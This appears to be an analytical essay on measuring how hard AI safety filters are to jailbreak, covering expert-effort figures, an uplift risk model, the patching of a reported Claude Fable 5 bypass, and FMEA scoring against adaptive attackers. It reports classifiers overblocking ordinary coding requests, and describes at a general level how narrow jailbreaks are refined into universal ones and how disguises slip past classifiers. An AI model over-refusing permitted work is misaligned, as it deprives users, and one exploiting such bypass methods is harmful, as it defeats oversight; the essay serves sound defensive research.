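The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures effort in expert time. Its red-teamers can react to what a model does, so its figures cover the kind of search that FAR.AI excluded. The best-known comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is between two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

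A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as an improvement "between model generations". But the comparison rests on one search per system. If search times follow an exponential distribution, an observed ratio of 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. The type of attack required is more persuasive evidence than the ratio, because the experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

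The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer's figure for its best-defended subject can therefore be a poor guide to how well the same model is protected on others. Davies also reports that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and it cautions that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

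In 2026 the institute's team needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so the six-hour result is not a decline from it. It may be an improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies reports for content outside biology.

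The results for GPT-5.6 show how much a lower bound depends on the search behind it. Penligent, a security vendor, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. FAR.AI found none on GPT-5.6 Sol after launch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had by then fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, and the institute tested long tasks in which the model used software tools. But the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods, and an analyst who had seen only FAR.AI's result would probably have expected a jailbreak to take much longer to find.

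### From effort to an estimate of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues propose one way to relate the two, for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

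The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests representing what someone would need along the way to causing harm. Red-teamers try to get these requests answered, and each red-teamer's results form a curve relating time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. A partly useful answer counts as a fraction of a request.

Account bans would interrupt the red-teamers too often, so the developer measures their effect separately. During the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds a time penalty for each of these simulated bans. A second team sets the penalty by working out how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them to longer periods.

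The next part, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, needs several estimates from experts: how many people attempt the harm each year (*a*), the expected damage from a successful attempt (*D*), and how much time people are willing to spend, described by a probability density *f*(*t*). They also estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, first without the model and then with an unprotected version of it. The annual risk in each case is

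risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making the work take longer. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day and needs *r* answers in total, the work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time from the red-team curves. To find the risk the model adds, the developer recalculates the risk with the delayed curve and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

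To see why the shape of *E*(*r*) matters, suppose a project needs 300 answers at 10 a day, and the share of people willing to work for at least *t* eight-hour days is *e*^(−*t*/30).

| Safeguards | Evasion time | Total time | Share willing to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 days | 37% |
| Each answer takes 1.6 hours of evasion | 60 days | 90 days | 5% |
| One universal jailbreak takes 7 hours | about 1 day | about 31 days | 36% |

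Having to evade the filter separately for each answer deters 86% of the people who would otherwise have completed the project. Having to spend seven hours finding a universal jailbreak deters about 3%. Even if novices needed 70 hours to find one, only about a quarter would drop out. By this calculation, the 40-fold increase that the UK AI Security Institute measured would do little by itself to deter someone who had already planned a month of work, unless bans or a lack of skill added much more time.

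Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that releases the model only if the initial risk estimate is below a set threshold, keeps the red team searching after release, and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing the risk approach the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that removes all protection. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the answers. They warn that a month would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days.

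The argument applies only to novices. It assumes that attempts are independent, that each takes at least two weeks, and that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Its main advantage over a recall figure is that critics can see and change each assumption.

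### Skill, automation and price

The effort needed to break a filter depends on who is attacking it. FAR.AI's expert succeeded 12 times as often per attack as random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so no single effort figure applies to a model. Critics could reasonably call the measure too subjective for a risk analysis, but recall also depends on who wrote the test prompts, and evaluators rarely describe those people when they report it. An effort figure is usable if the evaluator reports the searchers' skill, tools, access and incentives, and if the searchers are at least as capable as the attackers of concern. Clymer and colleagues make this last condition an explicit claim that the developer has to defend.

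Automation is a harder problem because it can make an effort figure obsolete without any change to the filter. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For anyone who has such a tool, effort should be measured in computing time and access to the model. Earlier figures for hours of expert work apply only to people who still search by hand. FAR.AI's figures already assume that the searcher has its software, so someone without it would have to spend more.

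Defenders can also automate their search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound of $14,200. A developer that searches on this scale and fixes what it finds should leave less for a small automated search to discover, although the number of hours doesn't measure how good the search was.

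Dollar cost is also an awkward measure because it depends on what the developer charges. If a company halved its prices, FAR.AI's formula would halve the cost to break its model, even if its safeguards stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.8 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, but needed only 3.5 times as many random attacks. Reporting queries and hours alongside dollars would avoid this confusion.

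### Weaker models and shared bypasses

An attacker who fails against one model can try another. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 gave equally useful answers about explosives, the attacker would need only enough effort to break the easier one, and the extra protection on Claude Fable 5 would prevent very little harm. FAR.AI draws the same conclusion about the weakest available model. Clymer and colleagues' calculation could account for this if the risk without the model included what people can already do with its competitors. This would reduce both the estimated risk from a new model and the estimated benefit of its filter.

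Switching models helps an attacker less when the best-protected model is also the most capable, or when all the available models protect a subject well. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four flagships, so by its measure an attacker had no easy alternative among them for biology. Models with public weights may still provide one. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can at least delay when a dangerous capability becomes easy to obtain and widely available, which gives others time to prepare.

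Sharing further weakens the measure, which counts only the effort behind the first successful bypass. If 100 people share a bypass that took seven hours to find, the search time works out to about four minutes per person. The effort required can still affect how often new bypasses appear and how many people can find them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers look for shared bypasses on the internet and buy those for sale on black markets at prices a novice could afford. Once a bypass is circulating, the number of people who benefit depends on how soon the developer closes it and whether the fix also stops close variants.

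## Recall after a patch, in the case of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported bypass. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with a retrained classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is the classifier's recall on a single attack, which Anthropic already knew about when it retrained the classifier.

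### What testing had found before the release

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June, Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These classifiers are a large part of what keeps the public from using abilities that Anthropic considers dangerous.

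Anthropic's launch post describes both static and adaptive tests. In a static test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some plainly worded and some disguised with 30 public jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none. In an adaptive test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short task and could restart or rewind when the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

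Skilled testers got further. The launch post says the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. SC Media reports that the institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had extended it to tasks with several steps after about two days of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which may be true for most people, but a few hours is not long for a specialist team.

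*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests in which 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, replayed jailbreaks it already knew. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are the company's own counts, and replaying old attacks favours a new filter. Still, those 11 worked on the first day, although the partner's 30 public techniques had all failed.

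### The bypass and the export controls

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on 11 June about a bypass its researchers had found. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

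Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) came out the same day. According to the statement, government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It had therefore aimed to leave only narrow jailbreaks easy and to catch the rest through monitoring. It added that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

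The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of the bypass. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its statement of 12 June, which described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

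### Whether the bypass reached anything dangerous

Anthropic's defence depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin larger than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier blocks every request it scores above 0.2. Requests in the margin score about 0.3, and clearly dangerous ones score about 0.9. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 gets the margin requests through, at 0.1, but leaves the dangerous ones at 0.7, well above the threshold. Anthropic argues that the bypasses reported so far were minor ones of this kind.

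A margin helps much less if a disguise makes a dangerous request look entirely harmless. Biswas found that prompt-injection detectors made this kind of error, scoring the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe. The size of the margin therefore isn't enough to show how well it protects against a new attack.

The margin also affects what counts as a miss. In a hypothetical test set, a filter blocks 594 of 600 clearly dangerous requests and 300 of 400 margin requests. Its recall is 99% if only the clearly dangerous requests count as harmful, but 89% if all 1,000 do. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about which requests should count as harmful.

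Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass was minor is that weaker models could produce the same results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls.

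Officials saw the bypass as far more serious and maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials went further and claimed that it opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. They also accused Anthropic of brushing off their concerns. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions rested on national security concerns (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

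The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. The claim about full cyber abilities comes from unnamed officials, and the weaker models' results count against it, although Anthropic ran that comparison itself. But the exploit code fits the margin argument poorly. It was harmless in the sense that weaker models could also write it, yet in a later post Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block.

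The evidence is also weaker on what the bypass could have produced with more work, because Amazon's results set only a lower limit. A narrow bypass can be developed into a broader one. Anthropic has described how US and British government testers, working on its earlier classifiers, automatically refined a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was judging the answers the bypass had produced, while the government was judging the model's underlying abilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

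I think the concern justified an urgent investigation, but a rule that any narrow bypass is grounds for withdrawal would be unworkable. Anthropic argued that such a rule would essentially halt new releases across the industry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise treats jailbreaks as unavoidable and recommends basing the response to each one on its severity. Anthropic has proposed a scale for the same purpose.

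### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, then measured how often it blocked that specific technique. After that training, the technique was a familiar attack, so this was the easiest of the four kinds of test described earlier. Anthropic says that in the few cases that still get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

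The result does show that the patch worked against the technique it targeted. That is useful because press reports had described the technique within days, and anyone could have copied it. If Anthropic's test included reworded versions of Amazon's prompts, a patch that blocked only their exact wording would probably have scored worse.

But Anthropic does not report how many attempts it tested or how much they varied. By the rule of three, about 300 attempts without a miss would support a claim of over 99% recall at 95% confidence, but only if the attempts were independent rather than near-copies of one prompt. Anthropic also gives no separate figure for variants kept out of training, which would be the best evidence on whether the fix extends beyond the reported technique.

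Suppose the patchy filter always misses 50 of 1,000 possible techniques, and an attacker picks techniques at random. The table shows the effect of two possible repairs, both of which completely block the reported technique.

| Repair | Recall on the reported technique | Static recall over all techniques | Average attempts to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 20 |
| Closes only the reported technique | 100% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
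| Closes the reported technique and 24 related ones | 100% | 97.5% | 40 |

The narrow repair barely increases the work of finding a new bypass and the broad one doubles it, yet recall on the reported technique is the same for both. Because Anthropic trained its classifier on a behaviour, the repair may well stop some related techniques, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how many.

Anthropic's post on the new classifier also gives no result for the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed before launch. FAR.AI's July benchmark found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5, but it excluded adaptive attacks and tested for much broader bypasses than Amazon's.

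When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Opus 4.8 might refuse some of these requests, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, blocking this output reduces risk very little. The patch is more valuable if the technique could have been developed into something that only Fable 5 can do, a possibility Anthropic plays down.

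Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, so outsiders cannot see what it tried or for how long. The reported verdict may be sound as a general judgement, but it is no evidence that the patch made much difference, because it also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past. According to Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

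### The cost in false positives

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from recognising the technique and how much from blocking more programming work.

Fable 5 was already strict before the patch. At launch, the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks and covers biology, chemistry and other subjects as well as cybersecurity. The average over all users can also be low even if the classifiers trigger often for a few of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

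Kahn quotes Moussouris's prediction that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. She argued that the technique consisted of ordinary defensive work. If so, a filter can block it only by blocking some of that work too. The 99% figure seems to contradict her claim that the bypass can't be fixed, but the increase in false positives supports her claim that a fix would hurt defenders, though the effect on them could be anything from a minor annoyance to a serious loss.

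Developers can later reduce how often classifiers block legitimate requests. Anthropic has since described improvements to Fable 5's biology classifiers as a way to widen access for researchers. However, those classifiers are separate from the cyber classifier, so the improvements are little evidence of how many coding requests it still blocks by mistake.

### How the speed of patching affects protection

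Each patch raises recall on the attacks the developer knows about. If the developer adds every reported bypass to its test set and retrains until the filter blocks it, recall on that set will keep returning to nearly 100%, however many bypasses attackers find. Protection over time depends on how often they find new ones and how long each keeps working.

Suppose attackers find new bypasses independently, at an average rate of *λ* per day, and each one works for an average of *T* days before the developer closes it. The average number open at any time is *λT*, and

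share of time with at least one bypass open = 1 − *e*^(−*λT*).

| Average time a bypass stays open | One new bypass every 30 days | One new bypass every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 3% |
| 14 days | 37% | 14% |
| 30 days | 63% | 28% |
| 90 days | 95% | 63% |

Making bypasses three times rarer helps a developer as much as closing them three times faster. The model can overstate attackers' advantage because a good repair may also close bypasses that nobody has found yet. It can also understate that advantage because discoveries may come in clusters when one person publishes a method and others vary it. The share of time also leaves out how many people know each bypass and what they can do with it.

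The time *T* starts when an attacker first finds the bypass, which may be long before the developer hears of it. The public had access to Fable 5 for just over three days before the suspension, so people could have used Amazon's technique for at most that long. Anthropic then had 18 days to retrain and test the classifier while the model was offline. Without the suspension, the bypass might have stayed open for up to three weeks, although negotiations with the government probably caused some of the delay. Taking a model offline closes every bypass at once, but it also cuts off all legitimate users, so a developer can't do it routinely.

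Retraining can be fast, but the developer first has to obtain examples of the new attack. Yang and colleagues' guardrail learned to block a new kind of attack from around 50 examples, at least on prompts that its novelty detector had flagged. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's argument that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. They argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

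Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring this traffic should help it find bypasses that nobody reports. But Anthropic deletes nearly all of the data after 30 days, so if it learns of a bypass only after three months of use, most of the evidence of who used it will be gone.

Outside reports are another source of information about jailbreaks, but they can go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and can publish once they agree on the timing with the company. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it has no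 equally open channel for biological or chemical jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity and how long they took to fix. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Testing variants would provide much of the information missing from the 99% figure, and the published repair times would let an analyst estimate *T* from data. No such figures appear to have been published for Fable 5 since its return.

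Outside testing before release can also shorten the time a bypass stays open, because developers learn of some weaknesses before the public has access. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found weaknesses in Fable 5 within a few hours. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic did not let the institute test the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. Other testers may have found whatever the institute would have found, but Anthropic gave up a source of early warnings.

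## Occurrence and detection ratings when an attacker drives both

In the running example, the filter's recall affects only the detection rating. The occurrence rating stays at 3 whether the filter catches 95% of dangerous requests or none, because FMEA rates the two separately. Rating them separately works for a worn guide tube but badly for an attacker, who decides whether to try, how often and in what form partly by seeing what the filter does.

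### What an occurrence rating assumes

Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* describes how FMEA teams should set the occurrence rating using field history, test results and experience with similar products, without considering severity or the likelihood of detection. In one example, a power steering pump delivers too little pressure because someone specified the wrong fluid, and the team rates this cause 5, for about one failure in 2,000. A better pressure gauge would make the fault easier to notice but would not change how often designers specify the wrong fluid.

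According to Accendo Reliability, controls that prevent a cause feed into the FMEA occurrence rating, so they can lower it. A content filter that catches dangerous requests could also count as a preventive control if it discourages people from making them. But to rate this deterrent effect, the analyst has to know how people respond to the filter, and records from before its introduction can't show that.

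A reader of the guide argued that software faults should always score 10 for occurrence, because a program that follows the same path makes the same error every time. Carl Carlson, who wrote the guide, disagreed because the rating measures how likely the fault is to be present at all. With ordinary users, a faulty path that few people take causes few failures. But an attacker looks for that path and then takes it every time, so a 10 is close to right for a bypass the attacker already knows.

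Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) state in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* that occurrence in FMEA reflects the likelihood of faults, not of attacks, and so matters little to security engineers. They still recommend FMEA tables to security engineers because the severity and cause entries help them decide which attacks to consider. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant of FMEA that scores the attacker and the system's exposure instead when the cause is an attack.

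Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, explains that past data are a poor guide to attacks because targeted attacks do not happen at random and the risk can change immediately when a new vulnerability becomes known. When Amazon's researchers found a bypass for Claude Fable 5's classifiers, their chance of success rose even though the classifiers had not changed.

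Some security methods keep the assumption anyway because it makes the calculation manageable. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating how often an organisation will suffer cyber incidents, assumes that attempts are independent of one another. Its result is only a lower bound where this assumption is too optimistic, as the paper notes. It also links the two quantities that FMEA separates, since attractive organisations tend to face more mature attackers, and maturity affects an attacker's chance of success. A language model that can help with more dangerous work may likewise attract more attempts and more capable attackers.

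### How attempts respond to a filter

Suppose a filter misses 1% of requests disguised in one way and 9% of requests disguised in another. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 95%. If attackers split 1,000 attempts evenly between the two disguises, 50 get through, matching the 5% miss rate on the test. If they learn which disguise works better and use it for 900 of the attempts, 82 get through, although the filter and the total number of attempts are the same.

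Let *A* be the number of attempts with a given disguise and *M* the filter's miss rate for it. Then, averaging over disguises,

average of *A* × *M* = (average of *A*) × (average of *M*) + covariance of *A* and *M*.

The covariance is positive when attempts concentrate where the filter is weak. In the example, the disguises average 500 attempts and a 5% miss rate, which multiply to 25 misses per disguise. The covariance adds 16, bringing the count to 41 per disguise and 82 in total. An analyst who multiplies the average frequency by the average miss rate leaves out the covariance, which accounts for 39% of the misses here.

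Deterrence can raise the priority number even as it reduces attempts and harm. Suppose a million conversations include 90 dangerous requests from casual users, of which the filter misses 5%, and 10 from determined users, of which it misses 60%. On average, 10.5 requests get through, so recall is 89.5%. If the operator then announces stricter penalties and half of the casual requests stop, an average of 8.25 of the remaining 55 requests get through, and recall falls to 85%.

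Harm has fallen by about a fifth, but the detection rating on Pandey and colleagues' scale has risen from 1 to 2. The new frequency lies between occurrence ranks 2 and 3, and Accendo Reliability advises taking the higher rank, so occurrence stays at 3. With a severity of 9, the priority number doubles from 27 to 54. Even with an occurrence of 2, it would rise to 36. The size of the increase depends on where the bands begin, but recall falls because the announcement deterred the users who were easiest to stop.

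Attackers can also investigate a defence before they commit to an attack. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker who can afford only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, so the defender might spend the whole budget guarding against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

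In this example, the probability of plan A is zero, 30% or 40%, depending on what the attacker can research. The defender may know nothing about that research, so understanding the defences better would not be enough to determine the probability. Against a chatbot, an attacker may need only a few blocked requests to do such research.

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A patient attacker makes few attempts and succeeds in a large share of them. If someone waited for a bypass to appear online before misusing a model, the operator's log would show the same pattern. Both the low frequency and the high success rate would result from that person's decision to wait.

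Publishing a risk estimate can change behaviour too. An attacker who avoids the attacks a defender ranks as most likely makes the ranking less accurate, while one who copies the attacks rated most likely to succeed makes it more accurate. These rules are deliberately simple, and people who want help with one particular weapon may have few alternatives. Still, publishing that a filter is weak could attract attempts, and publishing that it is strong could send people to another model.

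### Objections to multiplying the scores

A similar dispute arose over terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when US officials adopted methods from the analysis of nuclear reactor accidents. One common formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. FMEA's product has a similar structure, with occurrence in place of threat, detection in place of vulnerability and severity in place of consequence.

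Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors. He also objected to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents instead of modelling how they adapt to what they learn. He proposed that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence accordingly.

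The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in its 2008 review of a government tool for assessing the risk from 28 biological agents. The tool treated terrorists' decisions as random events and used probabilities supplied by experts. The reviewers accepted this approach for natural disasters but called it a "fundamental problem" for terrorism. They argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". In the running FMEA row, the team supplies the occurrence rating as an input before multiplying.

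The reviewers also rejected the tool's treatment of repeated attacks. They believed the first attack would change all the assumptions and parameter values, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. A first successful jailbreak can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because people can reuse it until the developer retrains the filter. An occurrence rating of 3 and a detection rating of 1 might be reasonably accurate before someone discovers the jailbreak but badly wrong afterward.

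A chapter of that review, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposes models in which attackers choose the most damaging option available. This is a cautious assumption, since a real attacker may have other aims or choose badly. The chapter also recommends red teaming as a relatively cheap way to discover what decision-makers have overlooked, but warns that it reveals weaknesses without directly showing how to divide money among defences.

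The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) distinguishes two problems with multiplying risk factors. If threat and vulnerability are only correlated, an analyst can in principle estimate conditional probabilities and still multiply them. Feedback is harder to handle, because a decision that changes one factor also changes the others. The review gives an example involving floods, which, unlike attackers, do not search for weak points in a defense. Better flood protection encourages people to build on flood plains, which increases the damage from a later flood.

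Even without correlation or feedback, multiplying ratings is unsound because the ratings only give an order. Braband criticised a draft standard for industrial security that multiplied a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. Letters would serve equally well on such scales, and B times C has no meaning. Doubling either rating doubles the priority number, even though the underlying frequencies can change by very different amounts. On Pandey and colleagues' scales, raising occurrence from 3 to 6 makes the cause 50 times as frequent. Raising detection from 1 to 2 could mean that recall falls from 95% to 80%, which makes misses four times as frequent.

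### Whether rough scores can still set priorities

Defenders of scoring can accept much of this criticism. Pandey and colleagues had 56 failure modes, and a team with a list that long needs some way to decide where to start. Accendo Reliability describes occurrence ratings as relative and subjective, so a team doesn't have to treat them as measured probabilities. The National Research Council rejected simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to calculate terrorism risk, but it accepted the three as a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts.

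Analysts can also give less weight to the factor they know least about. The National Research Council reports that the US emergency management agency cut the weight given to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programmes, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. A team assessing a filter could give more weight to severity, which it can rate without predicting how often people will attack.

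Barry Ezell, a risk analyst who defended the threat formula, objected that Brown and Cox relied on toy examples and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack. They also argued that the correlations missing from the formula can reverse its rankings, so the scores may be wrong even about priorities. Their earlier paper illustrates this with an invented record of attacks:

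| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is nearly twice as likely as attack A to succeed for elite attackers and exactly twice as likely for ordinary ones. But in the combined record, attack A appears about four times as likely to succeed as attack B, because elite attackers nearly always chose A. If the defender strengthens defenses against A and attackers move to B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. A developer who ranked jailbreak techniques by their success rates in a log could make the same mistake if experts preferred one technique and novices another.

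The example uses extreme numbers and does not explain why elite attackers would mostly avoid the method that worked better for them. It shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Rough scores are therefore still reasonable for comparing faults that do not respond to the controls, such as two causes of a server failure. They are less reliable for deciding whether to address a server failure or a jailbreak first.

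### When most harmful requests are not adaptive

A better defence of static recall, independent of the merits of FMEA scoring, is that most people who send harmful requests may try once and give up. If so, a test on prompts that nobody adapted to the filter represents most of the traffic it has to handle.

Suppose that a model receives 10,000 harmful requests, of which 100 come from adaptive attackers. The miss rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

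| Source of requests | Requests | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |
| Adaptive attackers | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.55% | 555 |

Overall recall is still 94.5%, so a static recall of 95% predicts the total number of misses fairly well. If every miss does the same harm, the defence succeeds, because the filter removes 94.5% of the harm and adaptive attackers cause only 11% of what remains.

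But overall recall barely depends on how well the filter performs against adaptive attackers. It would be 95.05% if the filter stopped all 100 of their requests and 94.05% if it stopped none.

The defence weakens if misses that reach determined users do more harm. The next table varies this ratio and keeps everything else the same.

| Harm per miss, adaptive attacker compared with ordinary user | Share of remaining harm from adaptive attackers | Total harm the filter prevents |
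|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11% | 94.5% |
| 10 times | 55% | 90% |
| 100 times | 92% | 67% |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 45% |

The two groups cause equal amounts of the remaining harm when the ratio is 8.25. The actual ratio could be much lower for insults or harassment, where an ordinary user can do harm with a single answer. It could be far higher for weapons, because most people who ask out of curiosity will never try to build anything. But many people who work at breaking filters do it for fun or research, which lowers the average harm per miss among adaptive attackers. There is no obvious way to estimate the ratio from a log, because the log records what people asked for and not what they did afterwards.

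The defence also depends on ordinary users not copying bypasses that others have found. If someone publishes a bypass and 1,000 of the 9,900 ordinary requests use it, with the same 60% miss rate, total misses rise from 555 to 1,105. Static recall is therefore a reasonable guide to common, low-stakes misuse while no bypass is circulating, but a poor guide to rare misuse that could do great harm.

### Rescoring the running example

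The original row has a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 1, for a priority number of 27. Recall across the mixed traffic is 94.5%, which would also give a detection rating of 1, so averaging in the adaptive attackers leaves the row unchanged.

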